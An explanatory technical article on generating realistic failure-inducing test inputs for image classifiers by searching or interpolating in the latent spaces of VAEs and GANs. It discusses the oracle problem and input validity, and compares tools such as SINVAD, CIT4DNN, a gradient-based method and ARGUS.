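# Generating realistic adversarial test inputs for deep neural networks by interpolating in a learned latent space

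## Testing an image classifier with generated images

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A test input generator is a program that makes new pictures to find ones that a trained classifier, called the model under test, gets wrong. Some generators alter pictures pixel by pixel. Others compress a picture into a list of numbers, called its code, change the code, and rebuild a picture from the result. One way to change the code is to move it part of the way towards the code of a picture from another class, so that a handwritten 4, for instance, becomes somewhat more like a 9. The aim is to produce a picture that looks like real data but still makes the classifier fail.

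### What a held-out test set misses

Developers usually judge a classifier by training it on one part of a labelled dataset and counting its correct answers on the rest, called the held-out set. This shows whether the network generalises to new images of the same sort, but much less about how it handles images unlike any in the dataset. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, observe that a dataset often fails to represent the inputs a system will receive in use, and that it is often infeasible to obtain a large, representative and correctly labelled test set.

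In a toy example from *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a network sorts pictures into faces and cars. One internal unit responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network labels a picture as a car whenever both respond strongly. It would therefore label a red-nosed face as a car. Very few photographs of faces include a red nose, so a random split of the data will probably put none in the held-out set, and the fault will go undetected however high the measured accuracy. Collecting more pictures helps only slowly, because someone has to label each one. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes labelled test data as costly and labour-intensive to acquire.

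Generated images get round the shortage, but some may be meaningless, and the classifier won't reject them. A square-root function can raise an error when given a negative number, whereas a classifier accepts any grid of numbers of the right size. Its last layer (the softmax) converts its scores into positive confidences that add up to one across the classes on its list. In Riccio and Tonella's example, a classifier of animal pictures labels a photograph of a car as an animal. A tester therefore can't tell from the predicted label that a generator has started producing meaningless images. Such an image may well get a different label from the one the tester expected, and the log then records another failure.

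### The oracle problem

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built a generator whose loop is fairly typical. It starts from a seed, an image that the model under test classifies correctly. It makes 25 slightly different versions of the seed's code, turns each into a picture and runs the pictures through the model. Then it scores each picture $x$ by

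$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x),$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the model's confidence in class $i$. If the model puts 0.60 on "4" and 0.35 on "9", a picture grown from a 4 scores 0.25. If the confidences shift to 0.45 and 0.50, the score is −0.05, the model has switched to "9", and the search stops with a find. Otherwise the program keeps the ten lowest-scoring codes, recombines and perturbs them, and goes round again, up to 250 times. The loop is black-box: it uses only the model's outputs, never its weights or internal activations. (Guo and colleagues survey a different tradition, which steers the search by how much of the network's behaviour the test inputs exercise.)

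The formula is weak because it depends on knowing the expected output. People labeled the images in the held-out set, but a newly generated image has no label, so nobody knows the right output for it. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

Researchers have mostly started from a seed image with a known label, made a change that is meant to be small, and assumed that the label still holds. DeepXplore (Pei et al.) instead runs several networks built for the same task on the same image and treats disagreement as a sign of a mistake. If one self-driving system turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. The tester does not have to label anything, but the method misses mistakes that all the networks share. Disagreement alone also does not show which network is wrong, or that any of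 them is wrong if the image has no right answer.

Either way, the output is a list of reported failures, which are generated inputs that the oracle counts as failures whether or not the model is wrong. A method's advertised error rate is the number of reported failures divided by the number of generated inputs.

### A 4 that turns into a 9

MNIST, the dataset on which most of this work begins, holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Take a 4 from it as the seed and a 9 as the anchor, the image of another class towards which the seed moves. Write $z_{\text{seed}}$ and $z_{\text{anchor}}$ for their codes. In the simplest case the mixed code is

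$$z_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{seed}} + \lambda\, z_{\text{anchor}},$$

with the interpolation factor $\lambda$ running from 0 (the seed) to 1 (the anchor).

An open-topped 4 and a 9 differ by little more than a gap at the top. In the digit model of *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025), changing a single number in the latent code shifts the point where the strokes meet in both 4s and 9s. *Flow Plugin Network for conditional generation* (2021) reports that a generator sometimes produced a 9 when asked for a 4, and suggests this may be because the two classes lie very close together in the latent space.

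Suppose the model under test switches from "4" to "9" early on the path (the values of $\lambda$ here are invented for illustration). At $\lambda = 0.2$ the arms of the 4 lean inwards, but any reader still sees a 4, so the model's answer of "9" is a real mistake. At 0.5 the gap between the arms has almost closed, and readers disagree about which digit it is. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call such an image truly ambiguous: more than one class has a non-zero probability given the image, and even a perfect expert could not tell which class is correct. At 0.7 the loop has closed and a reader sees a 9. The model correctly returns "9", but the oracle's expected label is still 4, so it records a failure.

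At the end of the path ($\lambda = 1$), every generated input is a 9. A flawless classifier labels them all "9", but the seed-label oracle expects "4", so it gives that classifier an error rate of 100%. The oracle can also miss real errors. A model that switches from "4" to "9" too late will label some clear 9s as "4", and the oracle will count these as passes because they match the seed's label.

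Weiss and colleagues distinguish a model's decision boundary, where it switches from one label to another, from the ambiguous zone, which is a property of the task rather than the model. Clear mistakes lie between the two, and this gap should be small for a good model. The better the model under test, then, the larger the share of reported failures that would not be real failures. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier experiment of their own that loosely fits this, in which failure-inducing images were more likely to be unrecognisable when the generator was working against a high-quality classifier than against a poor one.

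A path between two classes can also pass through images that belong to neither. Weiss and colleagues show a standard set of digit codes in which the straight line from the 0s to the 7s runs through the 4s. *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction* (2021), whose images morph smoothly from digit to digit, describes the space between the classes as containing shapes that have digit-like strokes but are not valid digits. Human judges have to determine how often all this happens in practice. As a first indication, in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors accepted only 11 of 25 failure-revealing MNIST images as examples of the seed's class when the generator ran unconstrained.

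### Valid, realistic, in-distribution, label-preserving

Papers in this field tend to call their images "realistic" or "valid" without specifying what they mean, but these words can refer to at least four different properties.

An image is valid if a person can recognise it as belonging to one of the task's classes. Riccio and Tonella require that a human can "confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". A digit halfway between 4 and 9 is a borderline case under this definition. A valid image need not be realistic, meaning that it need not look like a real picture. Their example is a digitally modified photograph of a dog that is still recognisable as an animal but would not pass for a real photograph.

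An image is label-preserving if a person still sees the seed's class in it. The seed-label oracle depends on this property, but a valid image can easily lack it. In one of Riccio and Tonella's experiments, the generators worked on photographs of house numbers and all started from the digit 5. One produced a plausible house number that human assessors read as a 1.

An image is in-distribution if it is likely under the distribution that produced the training data. Testers cannot compute this likelihood directly, so they often train a network to compress and rebuild the training images, then reject any new image that it rebuilds badly. Riccio and Tonella compared two such automatic validators with human judgement and found that they wrongly rejected some images and wrongly accepted others. MNIST training images all have a pure black background, so a validator may reject a digit with faint grey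 noise behind it, even though people can still read it easily. On photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand object classes, the validators accepted every generated image, including some that people could only describe as an incoherent patchwork, because the low-level textures were familiar and the validators checked little else.

Generated images can also look realistic without having the same distribution as real ones. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, used a two-sample test. They mixed real and generated images, trained a new network on part of the mixture to tell the two apart, and measured its accuracy on the rest. If both sets came from the same distribution, no network could do better than a coin flip. On MNIST, with digits from a generative adversarial network, all three types of network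 they tried easily separated real from generated images. One network was still right 80% of the time after the researchers blurred the images enough to smear the digits badly, and about two thirds of the time after they shrank each image to five pixels by five.

The test compares whole collections of images, so high accuracy does not mean that any one generated digit is improbable. It is also extremely sensitive. The same kind of network could pick out, with over 90% accuracy, real MNIST digits that had been blurred too slightly to notice. The generators in the study met a strict standard of "in-distribution" only on the most degraded images. Papers on testing that claim their images are in-distribution usually rely on a looser criterion, such as a reconstruction error below a threshold.

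Weiss and colleagues note that some researchers call an image invalid merely because it is out-of-distribution, even when it plainly belongs to one class. Closeness to the seed is distinct from both validity and being in-distribution. The digit with faint grey noise is nearly identical to its seed, pixel for pixel, but it is still out-of-distribution.

### Changing pixels, changing a model, changing a code

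Riccio and Tonella sort generators by what they alter. The oldest kind alters pixels. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole image, pastes a small patch of random pixels over it or blacks out squares. A related tool, DLFuzz, adds faint noise. Slight changes have the advantage that the image almost always keeps its class. Heavier changes can ruin the image, and DeepXplore's lighting effect turned some seed images into nearly blank white or black squares. A more basic limitation is that these tools only produce altered versions of their seed images, so they leave images that differ more from the seeds untested.

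A second kind works on a hand-built description of the input. DeepJanus, an earlier tool by Riccio and Tonella, converts a handwritten digit into vector graphics, moves the control points of the strokes and draws the digit again. The result is still made of pen strokes on a black background, so it looks like an MNIST digit. However, someone has to devise the description, and Riccio and Tonella found none that worked for ImageNet photographs. On colour photographs of house numbers, the same stroke model produced black-and-white outlines.

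Generators of the third kind alter a latent code, a position in the compact representation (the latent space) that a generative model has learned from data. SINVAD, for example, adds a random amount to one number in the code and decodes the result. Searching pixel values directly is inefficient because an ImageNet picture at the usual size consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and nearly every combination of them looks like static. A decoder trained on real images turns most codes near those of its training data into something image-like, so a search over codes wastes less effort. It also has fewer dimensions to search, with 512 in one of Maryam and colleagues' ImageNet models and 128 in another. The model learns what digits or dogs look like from the data, so no one has to define them by hand.

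Interpolation is another reason to work in latent space rather than pixel space. Averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 9 produces an image with one digit showing through the other. In a good latent space, the decoder can turn the average of their codes into a single digit with an intermediate shape. *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction* reports this behaviour for its digits.

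This approach has the drawbacks already shown by the example of the 4 and the 9, and it also depends on the generative model. A decoder can only recombine what it learned from its training set, and a latent space may contain gaps that decode to meaningless images. Riccio and Tonella attribute most of the invalid images from this family of methods to such gaps. A common precaution is clamping, which keeps every number in a code within the range that occurred during training. Maryam and colleagues found clamping essential for validity in preliminary experiments, but it doesn't prevent a 4 from changing into a valid 9.

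### Autoencoders, VAEs and GANs

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a short code $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ into an image $\hat{x}$ of the original size. Training adjusts both networks together to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Because the code is too small to hold every pixel, the encoder has to keep the information that matters most for reconstructing the image. After training, the decoder can also generate images from codes that don't come from any image. Training doesn't cover such codes, however, so a code between those of two real images may produce almost any output.

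The variational autoencoder, or VAE, addresses this by making the code slightly random. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every dimension of the code. The training procedure draws a code from that small cloud,

$$z = \mu + \sigma \cdot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

and the decoder has to rebuild the image from whatever came up. The quantity that training minimises has two parts:

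$$\text{loss} = \text{reconstruction error} + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big).$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the image's cloud departs from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve centred on zero). It pulls all the clouds towards the same central region, where they overlap. Neighbouring codes then decode to similar images, and there are fewer empty gaps. Interpolating between two codes requires both. The two parts conflict, though, because where clouds overlap, one code has to serve for several images, and the decoder tends to produce a blurry compromise. The overlap also places other classes between the two codes, as with the 4s between 0 and 7. A different design, the vector-quantised autoencoder, restricts codes to a learned list of vectors. The generator ARGUS builds on this design.

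A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder in its basic form. A generator $G$ turns a random code into an image, and a discriminator $D$ receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. The two train against each other on one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training adjusts $D$ to give real images high scores and generated images low scores, and adjusts $G$ to produce images that $D$ scores as real. No step compares a generated image with a particular original, so training does not favor blurry averages, and GAN images are often sharper than those from a VAE. GAN training is less stable than VAE training, and the generator may produce only a narrow range of images, a fault called mode collapse.

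With a VAE, a tester can encode a real, labelled picture and use it as the seed. A plain GAN has no encoder, so the seed is itself an image generated from a random code, and its label is the class that the tester asked a conditional GAN (one that takes a class as a second input) to draw. Discriminators are also useful outside GANs. Weiss and colleagues attached one to the latent space of an autoencoder that they trained on only two classes at a time, to force the codes of the two classes into separate clusters with a clear space between them. They used that space to get ambiguous images.

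Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, argue that VAEs and GANs lack the capacity for detailed, high-resolution images, and that this has kept most generative testing on simple datasets. Newer tools use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step and generate images starting from pure noise. Diffusion models are slow, which is a large handicap in a search that generates thousands of images. Maryam and colleagues measured 961 milliseconds for a diffusion model to generate one MNIST digit, compared with 0.27 milliseconds for a VAE. The diffusion model's latent code also had 16,384 numbers, about twenty times the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, so searching the latent space did not reduce the number of dimensions.

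### Testing is not attacking

Work on test generation borrows the word "adversarial" from research on attacks, and the two overlap enough to cause confusion. An attacker in the standard setting has an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for an image $x'$ such that

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\epsilon$ is a bound so small that people hardly notice the change. One success is enough to show that the classifier is not robust around that image. Riccio and Tonella consider this more relevant to security than to functional testing, since such finely tuned noise seldom occurs in the field unless a camera is broken. Weissl and colleagues draw the same line between robustness to small perturbations and functional behaviour.

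A tester wants to know how many different ways a model fails on inputs it might plausibly receive. Evaluations usually count the failures a generator finds within a fixed time or number of queries to the model. Near-copies can easily inflate this count, since a thousand similar images of one misread 4 show only one kind of failure, so some evaluations also measure how much the failures differ from one another.

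The bound $\epsilon$ also serves as the attacker's oracle, because if nobody can see a change, nobody needs to check whether the image's label still holds. Pei and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the changes in adversarial images have to stay tiny and invisible, or somebody has to check the results by hand. A generator that moves a seed's code towards another class makes visible changes.

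## SINVAD and CIT4DNN: searching and covering a latent space

Several years before ARGUS, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) moved seeds through the latent space of a GAN in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. A plain GAN has no encoder, so they trained an extra network, the inverter, to turn images into codes, which let them use a real image as the seed. They trained it so that decoding its code for a real image would give back roughly that image, and inverting a generated image would give back roughly the random code that produced it.

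Zhao and colleagues define the "natural adversarial example" of an image $x$ as the picture $G(z^*)$, where

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x).$$

Here $I$ is the inverter, $G$ the generator and $f$ the model under test, so $z^*$ is the code closest to the seed's code that decodes to an image the model labels differently. Two black-box methods search for $z^*$. The first draws 5,000 codes within a small distance of the seed's code, decodes them and queries the model. If no label changes, it widens the search range by 0.01 and tries again. The second starts with a wide range and repeatedly narrows it, which was about four times as fast with similar results.

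Zhao and colleagues ran the search on MNIST against a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) with 90.45% test accuracy and against LeNet, a small convolutional network with 98.71%. On average, the seed's code had to move 1.24 units to change the forest's prediction and 1.61 to change LeNet's. Across 80 neural networks, this distance rose with accuracy, and they suggest using it to compare classifiers when no labelled data is available.

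The same trend is a problem for a tester, because the more a seed has to be changed, the more likely it is to change class. Zhao and colleagues admit that they assume a small enough change preserves the class, and that after a large change the images look as if they belong to another class. In their small pilot study, with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, the images made against the forest scored 0.88 for looking handwritten, and those made against LeNet scored 0.71. The questionnaire covered how natural each image looked and which image was closer to the original, but not which digit each image showed. In their experiment with photographs of churches and towers, some generated images turned a tree into a tower, so a model that classifies those images as "tower" may well be right.

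### SINVAD

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, used a VAE, which has an encoder and so needs no inverter. Their latent code for MNIST has 400 numbers, about half the number of pixels in an image. They also used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View. SINVAD runs several searches in one latent space, each minimising its own fitness function.

The simplest search is a hill climb. It starts from a random code and goes through the numbers one at a time. To each it adds a random draw from a standard Gaussian, decodes the result and scores the picture, keeping the change only if the score falls. The score is

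$$\text{fitness}(x) = \lvert S(x) - s \rvert,$$

where $S(x)$ is the image's "surprise", a measure of how unusual the model's internal activations are compared with those for the training images, and $s$ is a target value that the tester picks. Because $S$ reads activations from inside the network, this particular search isn't black-box. SINVAD's other searches need only labels or confidences.

Kang and colleagues also ran the same search on raw pixels. Both versions reached similar fitness, but the pixel version produced something like static, while the VAE version produced a digit-like shape. They judged realism by eye because they consider human perception the only true guide. The 2020 paper illustrates the difference with a single pair of images, which is weak evidence for realism in general. The longer journal version, *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024),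 makes the stronger claim that the VAE's space is "well-aligned with human perception of what constitutes realistic inputs". Even if that is true, the search can still turn the seed into a realistic image of a different digit.

To find inputs that change the model's answer, SINVAD switches to a genetic algorithm. It encodes a test image $x_0$ and makes a population of codes by adding Gaussian noise to every number in the seed's code. It then decodes them and scores each picture $x$ by

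$$\text{fitness}(x) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N(x) = N(x_0), \\ \lVert E(x) - E(x_0) \rVert & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is the label from the model under test and $E$ is the encoder. The algorithm keeps the low scorers, splices pairs of codes together at a random point, adds a little more noise and repeats. The goal is almost the same as Zhao and colleagues': the closest picture to the seed that gets a different label.

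Such a picture will tend to sit just across the model's decision boundary. Kang and colleagues checked this with dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. Developers normally use it only in training, but here the researchers left it on and measured how much the model's confidences moved as different units dropped out. Their measure adds up, over all classes, the standard deviation of the confidence in that class. For 10,000 generated MNIST images it came to 0.7456, against 0.1365 for the ordinary test images. On a second dataset the values were 0.7853 and 0.0202. (The results table calls this dataset CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs, whereas the description of the experiments lists only MNIST and SVHN.)

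So the search does land near the boundary, as expected from its fitness function, but this doesn't show whether the model's boundary is in the wrong place. Kang and colleagues print an example that could be a 4 or a 9, and they present it as a success because it is ambiguous. That is reasonable for boundary testing, but the image would be worthless as a reported failure because neither answer is wrong.

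### Two networks, and pairs of classes

SINVAD can also look for pictures on which two networks disagree. Call the networks $A$ and $B$, and let $c$ be the label that $B$ gives the seed. The fitness is infinite as long as $A$ also answers $c$. Once $A$ gives another answer, the fitness becomes

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \big(2 + A_c(x) - B_c(x)\big)\,\lVert E(x) - E(x_0) \rVert,$$

where $A_c(x)$ and $B_c(x)$ are the two networks' confidences in $c$. If $A$ has dropped to 0.1 while $B$ still stands at 0.9, the multiplier is 1.2. If both are at 0.4, it is 2. A picture that splits the networks sharply can therefore beat one that is closer to the seed but leaves both of them unsure.

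This seems a better target than the single-network boundary, because a picture on which one network remains confident is less likely to be illegible. Kang and colleagues tried it on house numbers with a nine-layer network of their own and VGG-19, a larger, widely used one. They show a few of the resulting images and suggest that a tester might look for patterns across many of them. If grey backgrounds kept turning up, for example, one of the networks would probably have trouble with them. But they give no failure rate for this experiment and call the results "far from conclusive". The paper's numerical evidence on boundaries is the dropout figures above, which concern one network at a time.

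The last search in the 2020 paper, in some ways the most useful, accepts only pictures that the model assigns to a chosen target class, and it often fails to find any. Kang and colleagues repeat the search for each pair of classes, with 1,000 attempts per pair on MNIST, and call the share of successes the class escape rate. A high rate from 4 to 9 might only mean that 4s look like 9s. To see whether the rate also reflects faults in the model, they mixed up the labels of 0s and 1s in the training data to varying degrees and trained a new network each time. The escape rate between the two digits rose steadily as the labels got worse, but the error rate on the ordinary test set hardly changed until the mixing was severe.

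That experiment avoids much of the oracle problem. The digits look the same throughout and only the network changes, so a rising escape rate must come from the network, even if some pictures really have turned into the other digit. However, the experiment covers only one pair of digits, which people rarely confuse.

### Covering combinations instead of searching

Both methods so far favor images close to a seed, so a tester who has collected a thousand still doesn't know which kinds of digit remain untried. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) try to solve this problem in *CIT4DNN*, and their generator uses no seeds.

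It borrows from combinatorial interaction testing, a method for ordinary software with too many settings to try in every combination. The tester settles for covering every combination of values for any two settings, or any three. Suppose a handwritten digit varied in just three ways, each with two values. There would be eight kinds of digit, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Stroke | Slant | Width |
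|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thin | left | narrow |
| 2 | thin | right | wide |
| 3 | thick | left | wide |
| 4 | thick | right | narrow |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of their values. This is called 2-way coverage, and a table like this is called a covering array. Test 3 will expose a classifier that fails on every thick, wide digit, but all four tests will pass if it fails only on thick, wide digits that also lean right. Catching that fault for certain takes 3-way coverage, which in this small example means running all eight combinations.

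CIT4DNN applies the same idea to a VAE's latent code, so nobody has to name the factors. Each number in the code is a factor, and its values are intervals that are equally probable under the standard Gaussian. With four intervals, the cuts fall at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. CIT4DNN builds a covering array of these intervals. For each row of the array, it draws a number from each interval and decodes the numbers into an image.

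CIT4DNN's main experiments use 20 intervals per dimension and 3-way coverage. The MNIST code has nine dimensions, so the full grid has $20^9$ cells, or 512 billion. Nine dimensions form 84 sets of three, and each set has $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations to cover. Each test covers one combination in every set, so full coverage takes at least 8,000 tests, and CIT4DNN's array has 14,658.

The array depends on the number of dimensions and intervals, not on the dataset or the model under test, so a tester can compute it once and reuse it with any VAE that has the same number of latent dimensions. Shuffling the columns gives a new set of tests with the same coverage and takes almost no computation. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa had already used a VAE's latent space to measure the coverage of existing test sets in *Input Distribution Coverage*, and CIT4DNN's test sets score 100% on that measure by construction.

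Fully covering a latent space is of little use if the resulting images all look alike, so Dola and colleagues compared their digits with those from DeepHyperion-CS, a tool that searches for inputs that vary in human-chosen features (luminosity, pen moves and orientation). They sorted each tool's digits into grids by pairs of these features and counted the filled cells. A CIT4DNN set that combined ordinary and rare inputs filled more cells than DeepHyperion-CS did, and took under two minutes compared with an hour. This is good evidence of variety because DeepHyperion-CS is designed to vary these features, but it comes only from MNIST.

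### Asking for rare inputs

Dola and colleagues also wanted inputs that are improbable under the training distribution, because models tend to make mistakes on inputs that were rare in training. They find these inputs using the geometry of the Gaussian. In a space with many dimensions, most codes lie in a shell around the origin. Very few fall inside the shell, because there is so little volume there, and very few fall outside it. In the nine-dimensional MNIST space, 99% of codes are between about 1.3 and 4.9 units from the origin.

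Asking for rare inputs then means asking for codes at unusual distances from the origin. For a two-dimensional code, the band between the central 97% and the central 99% of distances consists of two rings. The outer ring lies between radii 2.898 and 3.255 and holds about 1% of all codes, and a matching ring lies near the centre. CIT4DNN builds a covering array for each ring, leaving out grid cells that don't touch it. If a draw lands in the right cell but misses the ring, a constraint solver finds another point that is in both. In Dola and colleagues' worked example, the solver finds the code (−0.2, 3.0), about 3.01 units from the origin.

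Drawing codes at random and discarding the common ones is much less efficient. For the rarest band tested, between the central 99.99% and the central 99.9999%, an hour of random sampling on MNIST drew 1.5 billion codes to find 158,000 usable ones, which covered 88% of the 3-way combinations. CIT4DNN covered all the combinations with about 16,000 codes in 74 seconds.

Inputs generated without a seed have no seed label, so the oracle is disagreement between two models trained on the same data. The models are classifiers for three of the datasets and predict an angle for the other two, where a failure means that the two outputs have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range. The table gives reported failures as a share of generated inputs, calculated from the average counts in *CIT4DNN*. For the classifiers, it also gives the sum of the two models' test error rates, which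 is the highest rate at which they could disagree on real test images.

| Dataset | Most possible on real test images | Central 99% of codes | Rarest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| TaxiNet (runway heading) | – | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Udacity (steering angle) | – | 6.0% | 6.0% |

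Dola and colleagues conclude that faults are denser among rarer inputs. Their results support this on four of the five datasets, very strongly for MNIST and rather weakly for the clothing dataset, but show no effect for Udacity.

The table also raises doubts about whether the generated digits are valid. The two MNIST models disagree on even the ordinary generated digits more than twice as often as they possibly could on real test digits. The VAE may be producing legitimate digits that are hard to classify, but it may also be producing ambiguous images between two classes, on which two good models can easily disagree. This doubt is stronger in the rare band, where the decoder works far from most of its training codes.

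The paper's evidence on realism doesn't settle this. Dola and colleagues compared CIT4DNN's pictures with random samples from the same VAE, using three automatic measures of how closely a set of generated images matches a set of real ones, and found no loss of quality. They also inspected samples by eye. These checks covered the central 99% of codes, and they show that the pictures are as good as the VAE's other pictures. Dola and colleagues expect that codes too far out will stop resembling the training data, and they leave finding where that happens to future work. Until people have looked at the rare digits and said what they see, it's hard to know how much of the jump from 5.2% to 19.6% is due to faults in the models.

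### CIT4DNN against SINVAD

Dola and colleagues ran SINVAD's two-network search as a baseline, with the networks from its published code. They gave it five hours per run on a graphics processor. CIT4DNN finished in under 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. For codes from the central 99%, it reached five times SINVAD's 3-way coverage and reported more failures on two of the three datasets. (The paper's introduction gives larger ratios, of 9 for coverage and 6.5 for failures.)

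The coverage figure is a little unfair to SINVAD, which isn't designed to cover those combinations as CIT4DNN is. The failure counts are more informative. On MNIST, SINVAD reported more failures than CIT4DNN, 842 to 671. But when Dola and colleagues reran CIT4DNN with two tests for each row of the array, it reported 1,339 in 50 seconds. A generator that ignores the model under test can therefore report more failures than a guided search simply because it needs much less compute. For rare inputs, CIT4DNN's lead was more than fiftyfold, though SINVAD's fitness function favours inputs close to its seed and doesn't reward reaching the rare region.

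### Following the gradient

A tester with access to the model's weights can do much better than random noise. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) uses a conditional VAE, whose decoder takes a class label along with the code. The label determines what the picture should show, and the code describes the remaining properties, such as brightness and size. The paper's main dataset contains German traffic signs in 43 classes, for which it uses a code of 16 numbers.

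The method draws a random code $z$, decodes it as class $c$, and computes which small change to the code would most increase the model's loss $L$, meaning its error on that class. It takes a step in that direction and repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L\big(f(D(z+\delta,\,c)),\,c\big)\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $f$ is the model and $\delta$ is the total change so far. With the default settings, each step moves every number in the code by $\alpha = 0.05$, no number may end up more than $\epsilon = 0.5$ from its starting value, and the search stops after 20 steps. This is the standard method for an adversarial attack, applied to the code instead of the pixels. The gradient has to pass back through the model under test, so the method isn't black-box.

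The method takes about 5 milliseconds per test. One traffic-sign classifier mislabelled 75.9% of the generated signs, compared with 7.8% of those made from random codes from the same VAE. For a better classifier, the rates were 44.2% and 1.7%. For two MNIST models, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 14.7% and from 0.3% to 23.9%. Failure rates also varied widely by class. In the first classifier's detailed results, the "bicycles crossing" sign failed 99.9% of the time and the "no entry" sign only 2.6%. Speth and colleagues attribute the low rate for "no entry" to the sign's distinctive colour and shape.

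In principle, the conditional decoder solves the problem of the 4 that turns into a 9, because a picture decoded as a 4 ought to stay a 4. The failure rate then depends on the decoder producing the requested class, which conditional generators don't always do. The search makes this weakness worse because it looks for images the model won't recognise as class $c$, and a badly drawn sign meets that criterion as well as a difficult one does. Speth and colleagues use the requested class as the correct label throughout. When they let each number in the code change by up to 1 instead of 0.5, the first classifier's failure rate rose to about 91%, and it would be surprising if all of those signs were still clear.

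They do offer one good piece of evidence that the failures have something to do with the model. They trained faulty classifiers by mislabelling signs with bright surroundings, then grouped the failing codes to see whether the fault showed up. For a classifier with 10% of its training images mislabelled, one large group lay 0.41 units from the point representing bright surroundings, while every group for the classifier without the fault was more than 1.09 units away.

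The search itself had a smaller effect, and random sampling already revealed much of the fault. In a test on one class, with a classifier trained on 30% wrong labels, about 1,000 of 2,000 random signs matched the fault pattern, and using the gradient raised this to about 1,200.

The random samples also give some support to Dola and colleagues' claim about rare inputs. Without any search, the failure rate on traffic signs rose from 2% to 33% as Speth and colleagues widened the range of each number in the code from ±0.5 to ±2. Codes at the origin produced no failures for any of the 43 signs. But the images may again have become less realistic as well as rarer, since Speth and colleagues note that codes far from the origin can decode into unrealistic images.

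They had less success with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The conditional VAE blurred every image it reconstructed, and they abandoned testing a classifier on that dataset. The other VAE methods would presumably have the same problem, and neither SINVAD nor CIT4DNN reports a full experiment on a dataset as varied.

### Where to look next

SINVAD's search is partly directed, although it is often described as undirected. Its fitness function guides the search mostly after the model has changed its answer, when it pulls the picture back towards the seed. Before that, every candidate scores infinity, so a code close to the boundary scores the same as one that has made no progress. The algorithm therefore has to cross the boundary by chance, by adding noise. It is less likely to reach one particular target class this way, which probably explains why targeted searches so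 often find nothing.

CIT4DNN has a different limitation. It chooses all its tests before running any of them on the model, so a strong model and a weak one get the same set. Dola and colleagues say that the technique isn't fault-directed, and *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), which introduces ARGUS, criticizes it mainly for this, because rare inputs may not expose a model's weaknesses. On MNIST, about 95% of the tests from the central region revealed no faults. That matters little when a test takes a few milliseconds, but more if someone has to check the pictures or if each query to the model is expensive.

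Gradients can give the search the direction it lacks, but only if the tester can see inside the model. The 2020 SINVAD paper contains another source of direction that doesn't require this access. To show that their latent space was well behaved, Kang and colleagues took two real images and decoded a series of points on the straight line between their codes. The decoded images stayed fairly plausible, unlike blends of raw pixels, and the model's activations resembled those for real images over more of the path than with pixel blending. The paper used interpolation only as an illustration and relied on random noise for its searches. But a dataset contains many images from other classes, and a black-box tester can search towards the code of any of them.

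## ARGUS: how it turns two images into a test input

ARGUS moves a seed towards images of other classes without searching at all. It encodes the seed and an anchor, mixes the two codes in a fixed proportion and decodes the mixture:

$$z_{\text{adv}} = \lambda\, z_{\text{other}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{orig}}.$$

This is the formula from the example of the 4 and the 9, with the seed's code now called $z_{\text{orig}}$, the anchor's code $z_{\text{other}}$ and the mixture $z_{\text{adv}}$. The ARGUS experiments use $\lambda$ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so most of the mixture comes from the seed.

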